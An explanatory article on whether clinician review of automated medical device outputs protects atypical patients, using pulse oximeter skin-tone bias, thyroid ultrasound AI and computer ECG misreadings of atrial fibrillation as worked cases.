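# Clinical review of automated medical device decisions, and whether it protects atypical patients

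## What clinical review is, and what it needs in order to work

In clinical review of an automated medical device, a clinician examines the device's output for one patient and can accept, change or reject it. These devices use algorithms to measure, diagnose or dose. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from light that passes through a finger, an imaging program marks suspicious areas on a scan, and an automated insulin pump calculates the next dose. They all make mistakes, and regulators and manufacturers often rely on clinicians to catch them. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone acts on them.

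How well clinical review works is an open question, especially for atypical patients. These are people whose body, disease or circumstances are rare or absent among the people on whom the manufacturer calibrated or tested the device.

Toro-Tobon, writing in the BMJ, describes an ordinary appointment in which an endocrinologist (a specialist in hormone disorders) examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound, finds a nodule and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may go through an unnecessary biopsy and further treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify leaving the nodule alone. If the tool turns out to be right, the cancer has had longer to grow and she may be liable for the delay. She could also postpone the decision by repeating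 the scan, asking a colleague or calling the patient back in a few months.

The story doesn't show whether the doctor or the machine was right, and sometimes the clinician is the overcautious one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* covers 1,009 nodules that all went to needle biopsy. Among those that surgery later verified, radiologists and the AI-assisted reading both caught every cancer, but the AI-assisted reading correctly cleared 72.0% of the benign nodules and the radiologists only 60.0%. A clinician who overrode that software on instinct would have sent some patients to needless procedures. Good review is therefore harder than being sceptical, because the clinician has to override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone.

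### What happens if the clinician does nothing

How much a patient's care relies on the clinician depends on how the hospital uses the device. The main difference between arrangements is what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the output has no effect on the patient until a person accepts it. The thyroid tool works this way, since its flag doesn't lead to a biopsy unless someone orders one. With a human on the loop, the device acts by itself, and its action stands unless the person monitoring it steps in. With an autonomous device, the result is used directly in care, and no clinician is responsible for checking each patient's result first.

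Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, draw nearly the same distinctions, except that their human-on-the-loop oversight is asynchronous, so staff may review selected actions shortly after they occur. Review at that point can correct a misdirected appointment letter but can't undo an injection. They recommend checking whether staff detect errors while correction is still possible.

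Real devices can combine these arrangements. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a semi-autonomous tool for prostate MRI with a rule-out pathway that sends uncertain scans to manual review. Passing a case to a clinician instead of deciding it is called deferral. It directs clinicians to the cases where the software's confidence is low, but doesn't protect patients when the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence.

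Having a human in the loop also guards against wrong actions much better than against missed ones. Taking no action until a clinician approves is a safe default only when the danger lies in acting. If the thyroid tool fails to flag a cancer, and the clinician has come to rely on flags to direct her attention, she has no output to accept or reject, and the patient goes home with the cancer undetected.

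### Population calibration and automation bias

A population-calibrated algorithm assesses individuals using settings or thresholds that its developers fitted to measurements from a group of people. Suppose a thyroid tool scores every nodule from 0 to 100, and its developers chose 60 as the cut-off for "suspicious". They would have picked 60 because, on their own collection of scans, it gave a good balance between sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom a test flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). That result gives little assurance that the cut-off will work for a patient whose tissue looks unlike anything in those scans.

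Using a tool in a new region can change how many false alarms it raises per patient, even when each nodule looks familiar. In *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console*, Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested a thyroid tool in a part of Germany where nodules are common because of a history of iodine deficiency. Their 118 patients had 276 nodules. If most of the extra nodules in such a region are benign, a tool with unchanged specificity will still raise more false alarms per patient there, because each patient has more benign nodules that it could misclassify.

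Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take their definition from earlier research, which describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They stress that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system nearly always works. If nothing bad happens for a while, the person checks less and less, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, describe the end point as a clinician who merely confirms the machine's output.

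A device builds up its good record mostly on typical patients, because most patients are typical. The clinician learns from that record how much checking is worthwhile, and she then checks just as lightly for an atypical patient, whom the calibration doesn't fit. Reliability on the majority can therefore make review worse for the minority, even if nobody involved is lazy or careless by temperament.

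Clinicians can also defer too little. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, warns of confirmation bias, in which a clinician welcomes the AI's conclusion when it matches her own and dismisses it when it doesn't. One proposed remedy for undue deference is to have the clinician reach her own view before she sees the output. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case first partly reduces their deference to the machine's answer, though users like such systems less. This remedy could plausibly feed confirmation bias, since the clinician would then have a view to defend.

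### What a reviewer needs

In a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement is not enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to dispute it, and be able in practice to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls these conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. Some of these terms are more demanding than the Duke summary, since a doctor who has ten minutes but is interrupted four times has time to check the output but little cognitive space.

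Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, had already asked what a person needs to reduce a risk, and their list of four requirements only partly overlaps with this one. Causal power means the person can change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough about her situation to see what to do and when. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it through. Fitting intentions means she wants to do the job properly.

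| Condition in Duke Health's summary | In the thyroid case | Nearest requirement in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knowing which nodules the tool tends to misjudge | Epistemic access |
| Time | Minutes to look at the nodule again | Epistemic access, and causal power if the chance to act is very brief |
| Authority | Permission to leave a flagged nodule alone | Causal power |
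| Ability to intervene | A way to stop the referral that follows from the flag | Causal power |
| No counterpart | Being alert enough to look properly | Self-control |
| No counterpart | Caring more about this patient than about clearing the list | Fitting intentions |

The van de Sande list is practical because a hospital can supply everything on it by training staff, lengthening appointments, writing a policy and fixing the software. Sterz and colleagues list problems that would remain after all of that, including sleep deprivation and jobs so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions by default.

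Working conditions shape a reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if an override requires a written report, a person who fears she can't explain herself well may let the output stand. The endocrinologist is in this position, since an override means paperwork and legal exposure for her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, from outside medicine, of how tedium affects reviewers. The researchers gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

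Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. On their account, a clinician who lacks any one of these is not responsible for an error she failed to stop, even if stopping it was part of her job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also worry about organisations that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

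### Does either list secure independent evidence?

The endocrinologist could know the tool thoroughly and have half an hour free, full authority and a working override button, yet see nothing of the patient except the tool's verdict. She would meet all four conditions as Duke Health words them, but she could not tell a good flag from a bad one. She would know how often the tool errs, and perhaps on what sort of patient, but not whether it had erred this time.

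Epistemic access does better, since a person with only the verdict lacks sufficient knowledge of her situation. But the requirement describes the result without specifying what a hospital should provide to achieve it, and most of the aids that Sterz and colleagues list under it concern understanding the system or training the person. So neither list explicitly requires independent evidence, though the second implies the need for it.

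Other sources discuss the evidence a reviewer needs to check an output. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* requires, among other conditions, that the clinician can inspect the underlying clinical information. Tambone and colleagues call for "epistemic independence", the capacity to judge an output against clinical evidence and information about the particular patient without having to reconstruct how the algorithm works. Gaube and colleagues list cues that a reviewer might use, including disagreement between the output and a valid outside benchmark, and signs that the setting differs from the one in which developers trained the model. From here on, "meaningful review" means review that can change the outcome because the reviewer has such evidence, along with the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to correct an error.

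Independence comes in degrees. The endocrinologist can look at the ultrasound image herself to check the tool's reading, but a poor image will distort both readings. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 20 people, from medical students to experienced physicians, each scanned the same five patients and then applied an AI tool called S-Detect. *The human variable* (Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that the tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% among the experienced physicians alone. The patients and the software were the same, so much of the difference came from the scanning, although with only five nodules each, one changed result moves the figure by 20 percentage points. Cells from a needle biopsy would be far more independent of the image, but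 the clinician was hoping to spare the patient that procedure, and independent evidence often has a drawback of this kind.

### Three ways to be atypical

The word "atypical" covers people in rather different positions, and a reviewer who could help one may be no use to another.

Some atypical patients belong to a group that the calibration data under-represent, and the device may err in the same direction for all of them. A clinician who sees a few such patients a month is unlikely to notice the pattern, but an analyst can find it by comparing error rates between groups, provided that someone recorded the groups. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend looking for such differences while the software runs silently, before any clinician sees its outputs. The differences are harder to find when groups overlap. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that harms to people at the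 intersection of several disadvantages go undetected under any scheme that assumes a single neutral reviewer.

Other patients have a rare condition or a rare combination of ordinary ones. There may never be enough of them for an analyst to study as a group, so a clinician who knows the case has a better chance of catching an error. Tambone and colleagues describe a hypothetical child with complex congenital heart disease who takes several medicines. A model predicts a raised risk of a harmful drug reaction and suggests changing one of them. The clinician has to ask whether anyone has validated the model on comparable children. Even a sound prediction doesn't settle whether to change the drug. Changing it makes sense if an equally good alternative exists, but may be dangerous if the current drug keeps the child's heart stable.

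Finally, a patient may fall outside the device's intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and conditions for which a regulator authorised it, as stated in its labelling. The simplest case is a child examined with a tool authorised for adults. The reviewer must know the labelling well enough to notice that the device shouldn't have produced an output for this patient. She doesn't need to work out whether the output is right. An out-of-scope patient needs what Gaube and colleagues call handover, where a person takes over at the edge of the system's competence, which they distinguish from error detection, where a person picks out individual bad outputs.

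One person can be atypical in all of these ways at once, as the child with heart disease might well be. Software can sometimes help by flagging cases it may not handle well. Poursoltan and colleagues point to conformal prediction, which lets a model give the equivalent of "I don't know" when its training data don't represent a case well enough. In the version that Sterz and colleagues describe, the model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it contains several, a human chooses. But the guarantee is usually an average over patients like those used to tune the method, so it can hold overall while failing for a small group.

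### When review lowers the error rate

Reviewers also make mistakes that the device didn't, and Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. Simple arithmetic shows when the errors that review corrects outweigh the ones it adds.

Let *e* be the share of device outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The errors she misses amount to *e*(1 − *c*) and the errors she adds amount to (1 − *e*)*w*, so that

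error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review therefore helps only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, meaning that it catches more errors than it adds. The formula suits yes-or-no decisions such as whether to biopsy, where overturning a wrong answer gives the right one. It suits decisions about doses less well. It also counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as one error each, although patients would not consider them equally bad.

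Dividing through shows that *c*/*w* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. If a device is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. This standard is demanding, and it becomes more so as devices improve. A reviewer needs independent evidence to overturn wrong outputs more often than right ones. Without it, she can't distinguish them, so she overturns both at the same rate (*c* = *w*), and her review helps only if the device is wrong more than half the time.

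The trial by Edström and colleagues offers a real tally of this sort, although in this case humans judged first and the AI gave the second opinion. Athreya and colleagues report that participants changed their biopsy recommendation 11 times after seeing the AI's output, 4 times for the better and 7 for the worse. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 69.8% to 69.3%. With five nodules, only one malignant, the trial can't establish much about thyroid AI, but it does show why anyone who counts the errors that a second opinion fixes should also count the ones it causes.

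An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on atypical patients. A device serves 1,000 people. For the 980 typical patients, it is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers catch half of its errors. For the 20 atypical patients, it is wrong 30% of the time, and reviewers catch only a fifth of its errors. In both groups, reviewers wrongly overturn 3% of the correct outputs.

| Group | Patients | Device errors | Caught by review | Added by review | Errors after review |
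|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 980 | 49 | 24.50 | 27.93 | 52.43 |
| Atypical | 20 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 5.22 |
| All | 1,000 | 55 | 25.70 | 28.35 | 57.65 |

Among typical patients, review slightly increases errors, from 49 to about 52. This is because reviewers have 931 correct outputs to spoil and only 49 wrong ones to fix, not because they are bad at their job. Among atypical patients, the same staff catch a much smaller share of the errors but still reduce them from 6 to about 5, because the device is wrong much more often for this group. The margin is thin, and review would harm these patients too if staff caught less than 7% of the errors in this group.

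The device's overall error rate is 5.5%, which doesn't show that it fails nearly one in three atypical patients. Even halving the errors in that group would lower the overall rate only to 5.2%, a change that a hospital might attribute to chance. Review raises the total from 55 errors to almost 58, so a manager who looked only at the total would cancel it, without seeing that it prevents about one error among atypical patients while adding about three among typical patients. Reviewing only the 20 atypical patients would result in about 54 errors, fewer than either keeping or cancelling review, but someone would have to identify those patients beforehand.

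## Pulse oximeters: an error the clinician cannot see

Pulse oximeters are a fair test of clinical review because doctors and nurses look at the readings all day and are free to doubt them. The patients with the least reliable readings are also neither rare nor hard to recognise. Studies going back four decades have found that the devices can read too high in people with dark skin, but a clinician looking at the screen can't tell which readings are wrong.

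A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that transports oxygen) in a patient's arteries that is carrying oxygen. According to BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones*, a reading of 95% to 100% is normal for most people, and readings below 90–92% are generally considered low and need medical attention.

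### From light to a percentage

Haemoglobin absorbs light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so it looks bright red with oxygen and a deeper, purplish red without it. The oximeter's clip shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much comes out. Skin, bone and other static tissue absorb a steady amount. Each heartbeat pushes arterial blood into the finger, which dims the light slightly. This flicker comes mainly from arterial blood, whose oxygen level the clinician wants to know.

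For each colour, the device divides the size of the flicker (AC) by the steady level of light (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared result. Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024), in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, give the formula for this "ratio of ratios", *R*:

*R* = (AC red ÷ DC red) ÷ (AC infrared ÷ DC infrared)

Blood with plenty of oxygen absorbs little red light, so the red flicker is small and *R* is low. As oxygen falls, *R* rises.

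The device still has to turn *R* into a percentage. Theory alone can't do this accurately, because the basic law of light absorption doesn't account for light scattering in tissue. Manufacturers therefore fit a curve to measurements from people. Healthy volunteers breathe gas with less and less oxygen while researchers sample their arterial blood, and the manufacturer matches each value of *R* to the saturation in the sample. *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation* describes the volunteers as non-smokers with normal body temperature, and notes that every manufacturer has its own curve. A pulse oximeter is thus a simple population-calibrated algorithm that applies one curve to everybody.

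Suppose the steady light level is 2,000 units for both colours, the red flicker is 14.4 units and the infrared flicker is 20. Dividing each flicker by the steady level gives 0.0072 for red and 0.0100 for infrared, so their ratio, *R*, is 0.72. A common textbook formula approximates the oximeter's reading, SpO2, as 110 − 25*R*, which here gives 110 − 18 = 92%.

Commercial curves differ from this line and from each other. *A comparative study of accuracy in major adaptive filters* uses the approximation alongside a formula from the chip maker Maxim, SpO2 = −45.06*R*² + 30.354*R* + 94.845, which gives 93.3% for the same *R*. At *R* = 1, the approximation gives 85% and Maxim's formula gives 80%. Narayana Swamy and colleagues fed identical artificial signals to several commercial models, and the displayed readings agreed fairly well at high saturation (96% to 98%) but ranged from 66% to 76% at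 the lowest level. Manufacturers keep their curves secret, so a clinician can't look up how her device converts a given signal into a reading.

### What breaks the calibration

The curve holds only if the patient's finger behaves like the volunteers'. In critically ill patients it may not, because low blood pressure or the drugs used to raise it can reduce blood flow to the fingers. The flicker then becomes faint, leaving the device with little signal.

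Abnormal haemoglobin causes a different problem. Carbon monoxide turns some haemoglobin into carboxyhaemoglobin, which can't carry oxygen. Methaemoglobin, another altered form, can't carry it either. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) explains that an oximeter reports oxygenated haemoglobin only as a share of the haemoglobin that can carry oxygen. If 78% of a patient's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen, 2% could carry it but isn't, and 20% is carboxyhaemoglobin, an oximeter that worked perfectly would show 78 ÷ 80 = 97.5%. Detecting the abnormal forms takes a co-oximeter, a laboratory instrument that shines more wavelengths of light through a blood sample.

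The effect of skin pigment is harder to explain. Melanin, the main pigment, absorbs more red light than infrared, but in theory this shouldn't affect the reading. If melanin removes half of the red light, it halves both the red flicker and the steady red level, so the loss cancels out of *R*. Narayana Swamy and colleagues tested this by placing filters of synthetic melanin between a signal simulator and the oximeters, and the readings did not rise.

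They suggest that real skin differs from a filter because melanin also increases scattering. Scattered light takes a longer path through the tissue, and the path lengthens more for red light than for infrared. This could shrink the red flicker relative to the steady red level, which would lower *R* and raise the reading. They present this as a hypothesis that needs further work. A small distortion would be enough, since in the example above a fall in *R* from 0.72 to 0.66 raises the reading from 92% to 93.5%.

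A curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers can't correct for the error, whatever causes it. Narayana Swamy and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asked for only two dark-skinned participants or 15% of the group, whichever was larger.

Two hospital models in the experiment gave no reading through the darkest filter. This failure is a crude form of deferral, and it is safer than a wrong number because a nurse will notice a blank display.

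### How a device can pass its accuracy test and still fail a group

The standard test of an oximeter measures its average accuracy as the accuracy root mean square, or Arms. This is the square root of the average squared difference between each reading and the value from the matching blood sample. For any group of people, Arms squared equals the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation of the errors.

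Suppose 85% of the participants have light skin, and their readings are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The other 15% have dark skin, and their readings have the same standard deviation but average 3 points too high. Arms is 2.0 for the light-skinned group, √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 for the dark-skinned group, and √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13) = 2.3 for everyone together. The device would pass a limit of 3, even though it would typically show 93% for a dark-skinned patient whose true saturation is 90%.

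### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial samples in the records of patients at several hospitals to look for occult hypoxaemia, which is low oxygen that the oximeter misses. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* defines it as an arterial saturation below 88% despite a reading above 92%. It reports that the study covered 10,000 patients and that Black patients were two to three times as likely as white patients to have occult hypoxaemia.

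Other studies have found the same pattern. VUMC News' *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022) describes a study by Seitz, Semler and colleagues of 1,024 patients on ventilators between 2018 and 2021. At readings of 92% to 96%, low oxygen was three times as frequent in Black patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 9,023 pairs of readings and blood samples from 1,061 children. Hidden low oxygen appeared in 9.6% of cases for Black children and 5.8% for white children. The average overestimate differed much less, at 4.3 points for Black children and 3.5 points for white children.

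Because these studies relied on old records, they used race as a stand-in for skin colour, and the reading and the blood sample could be minutes apart. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, recommends that future clinical studies specify the make, model and sensor, measure skin pigmentation objectively, take the reading and the blood sample at the same time, and account for abnormal haemoglobins.

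Whether the error harms patients depends on what clinicians do with the reading. Narayana Swamy and colleagues cite work by Crooks and colleagues on patients at transfer to intensive care. White and non-white patients had similar oximeter readings, but the non-white patients had less oxygen in their arterial blood and were breathing faster. One would expect this if staff used the reading to decide when to transfer patients, but it could have other causes, such as non-white patients reaching hospital later in their illness.

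*Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* says that further studies have linked the error to delayed COVID-19 treatment and delayed oxygen. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, finds that patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently do worse than those without it. It describes the evidence that the clinical harm differs by race as suggestive but insufficient for firm conclusions, because the studies are few, use different definitions and mostly measure the effect indirectly. The evidence that oximeters miss low oxygen is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much treatment patients lost as a result.

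### Prospective studies since 2024

The largest recent study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), fixes several of the earlier problems. It tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. It compared 11,018 oximeter readings from 903 adults in 24 intensive care units with arterial samples taken immediately afterwards, and measured skin colour with an instrument.

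For the same true saturation, the devices read on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. The difference in missed cases was far larger. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the oximeter still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the model. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below, so these readings would not have prompted a patient at home to call anyone. False alarms were less common in people with darker skin.

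A small shift can have such a large effect because many readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose a device shows 92.5% on average for light-skinned patients whose true saturation is 92%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 16% of its readings will exceed 94%. If the average is 1.5 points higher for dark-skinned patients with the same true saturation, half of their readings will exceed 94%, and the device will miss low saturation about three times as often.

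The average readings in the EquiOx study seem to contradict this. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the study enrolled 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco and collected 1,760 simultaneous pairs of readings. The typical oximeter reading was 1.7 points too low overall, and too low in every skin group. The adjusted difference between dark and light skin was only 0.5 points, and readings were on average closer to the truth in people with darker skin. But a fifth of the readings were too high, and these were more likely in patients with dark skin, poor circulation or low oxygen. According to Healio's report on the conference presentation (2025), the devices were especially poor at detecting low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

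Martin and colleagues' findings reconcile the two results. All five devices they tested read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Dark skin pushes the reading upwards throughout the range, so it partly cancels the error at high saturations and adds to it at low ones. Most samples come from patients with adequate oxygen (in this study, only 16% showed a saturation of 92% or less), so an average over all readings mostly reflects patients who were not in danger.

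Some studies find that skin tone has little or no effect. In *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants, only one of whom had dark skin. Stronger evidence comes from *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*, which pooled over 10,000 data points from nine studies of a single device. The only significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%.

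The manufacturer Masimo is running its own prospective trial, INSPIRE, which measures skin tone objectively. Medical Economics (2025) suggests its early results show similar performance across skin tones, but the full results were still to come.

These results may all be correct for the devices tested. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024), healthy volunteers wore different models while breathing low-oxygen gas. Martin and colleagues report that nine of the 11 models performed worse in participants with the darkest skin, so two did not. Healthy volunteers have good circulation, and poor circulation makes the skin-tone error worse, so a device that does well in the laboratory may do less well in intensive care.

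### Why looking at every reading didn't help

Clinicians on hospital wards review pulse oximeter readings, but even those with the knowledge, time and authority to reject a reading usually lack independent evidence of the patient's blood oxygen level.

An arterial blood sample would reveal the error, but drawing one is painful and slow, and it measures oxygen at only a single moment. Clinicians use oximeters largely to avoid taking these samples. A worrying reading gives them a reason to take one, so they have a good chance of discovering a falsely low reading, but falsely high readings tend to go unchecked because they are reassuring. Most errors that harm dark-skinned patients are falsely high readings. Clinical review therefore corrects unnecessary alarms better than it corrects missed illness.

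The research depended on the same samples. Martin and colleagues could compare thousands of pairs of readings because their patients already had tubes in their arteries for routine blood tests. Few patients on an ordinary ward have these tubes, and nobody at home does. Analysts found the pattern by pooling records, but a doctor could treat dark-skinned patients for years without seeing it, because she would rarely learn which cases had been missed.

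Clinicians do have some weaker evidence. Martin and colleagues advise them to read the number alongside other clinical information and to give more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin. But their results suggest that trends will understate a decline, because the devices read low at the top of the range and high at the bottom. If a patient's true saturation fell from 97% to 89%, the readings might fall only from 96% to 91%. A constant error, such as always reading 2 points too high, would not affect the trend.

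Symptoms can also fail to reveal low oxygen. Narayana Swamy and colleagues describe "silent hypoxia" in COVID-19, where blood oxygen drops suddenly but the patient doesn't feel breathless. An earlier blood test offers limited help too. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined general wards in US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019. When a recent arterial sample had agreed with the oximeter, a later normal reading offered some reassurance for white patients but less for Black patients, because their readings varied more from one occasion to the next.

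### Could clinicians correct for skin tone in their heads?

If oximeters read too high in dark-skinned patients, a clinician could subtract a point or two from the reading. This would catch some missed cases of low oxygen. It would also cause more false alarms, but dark-skinned patients currently have fewer of them, so some increase may be acceptable.

Clinicians cannot easily know how much to subtract from a reading. In the study by Martin and colleagues, the model of oximeter mattered at least as much as the patient's skin colour. The worst model missed 26.9% of low saturations in lighter-skinned patients, while the best missed 7.6% in darker-skinned patients. A clinician who corrected by skin colour alone would worry about the wrong patient if a lighter-skinned patient wore the worst model and a darker-skinned patient wore the best. The right correction also depends on the true saturation,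 which the clinician is trying to find out. If a healthy dark-skinned patient's oximeter already reads slightly low, subtracting 1.5 points makes the reading less accurate.

Individual variation is another obstacle. In EquiOx, the average difference between dark and light skin was 0.5 points, but the overall Arms was 3.9 points. Subtracting the average difference would leave nearly all the error in any one patient's reading. Martin and colleagues found that the oximeters tended to separate low from adequate oxygen less well as skin became darker, whichever threshold they used. Moving the threshold for dark-skinned patients can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't make the reading better at separating the two groups. Martin and colleagues conclude that their findings can't support a single rule for clinical practice.

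The clinician could use the same knowledge better by taking arterial blood samples more readily. She could treat a borderline reading in a dark-skinned patient who looks unwell as a reason to test, instead of changing 94% to 92.5% in her head. This would mean some extra painful samples, but it would give her real evidence. It works only where someone can draw and analyse arterial blood, which excludes patients at home.

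### The FDA's draft guidance

The alternative is to fix the devices before they reach patients. In January 2025, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* proposed much more demanding tests. Manufacturers would test each oximeter on at least 150 healthy people, excluding anyone whose measurements were used to calibrate it. They would classify participants' skin tone on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, with at least a quarter of participants in each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard, which is under revision, requires only ten people and sets no requirement on skin tone.

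The draft keeps an overall limit of Arms below 3% and adds limits on the gap between groups. The average error would have to differ between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. The hypothetical device described earlier, which passed on its overall average while reading 3 points too high in dark-skinned people, would fail these limits.

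Martin and colleagues think the limits may still be too loose. A gap of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they observed, and the devices they studied missed far more low saturations in darker-skinned patients. The draft regulates the average error, but patient safety depends on how often the device misses low oxygen near the threshold for treatment.

In late June 2026, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still described the guidance as a draft. The FDA had accepted comments until March 2025, and Van Alstin's *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* reported that a final version was due that year. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and it would not cover oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA doesn't review before they go on sale.

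The FDA also plans to publish a list of oximeters whose labels say they perform comparably across skin tones, which hospitals could consult when choosing a model to buy. For darker-skinned patients in the English study, the share of low saturations missed ranged from about one in 13 to more than half, depending on the model.

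## Electrocardiograms and scans: what clinicians do when the machine is wrong

A clinician who doubts an oximeter reading has to draw blood to check it. With an electrocardiogram or a scan, she can check the computer's interpretation against the tracing or image that comes with it. These devices therefore show how often reviewers correct errors they have the evidence to detect.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Tracings have come with a computer interpretation of the rhythm since the mid-1970s. ECGpedia's *Accuracy of Computer Interpretation* quotes a 2007 statement by American cardiology bodies that a physician has to check every computer report. Cardiologists call this check overreading.

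### False atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating in rhythm, which raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. On an ECG, the beats are irregular and lack P waves, the small bumps that precede normal heartbeats. Ordinary extra beats also make a rhythm irregular, so a reader has to look for P waves to tell the two apart.

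Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-read 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG had not corrected the mistake. Thirty-nine patients then received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

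Doctors thus caught the error for about three quarters of the patients. But 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to remove because a later normal tracing doesn't contradict it.

Doctors in Swedish primary care caught fewer errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined ECGs from 31 health centres in the first half of 2016. The computer had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that calls for the same anticoagulants, in 988 patients, and 89 of them (9%) had neither. It was wrong in 34% of flutter readings and 7% of fibrillation readings. The researchers found the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients, and in 36 of those cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the error.

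Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of a false reading. None had a recorded major bleed, but this is weak reassurance. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, so twelve patients would be expected to have only about one every two or three years.

Some of the mistakes were hard to see. In about half of them, extra beats had made a normal rhythm irregular, and the P waves could be small. Because general practitioners need such broad knowledge, Lindow and colleagues don't expect them to read ECGs as well as specialists do. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, and the diagnosis was corrected every time. This may slightly overstate how well cardiologists catch errors, since a doctor who asks for help already suspects that something is wrong, but it suggests that many of the other errors were correctable too.

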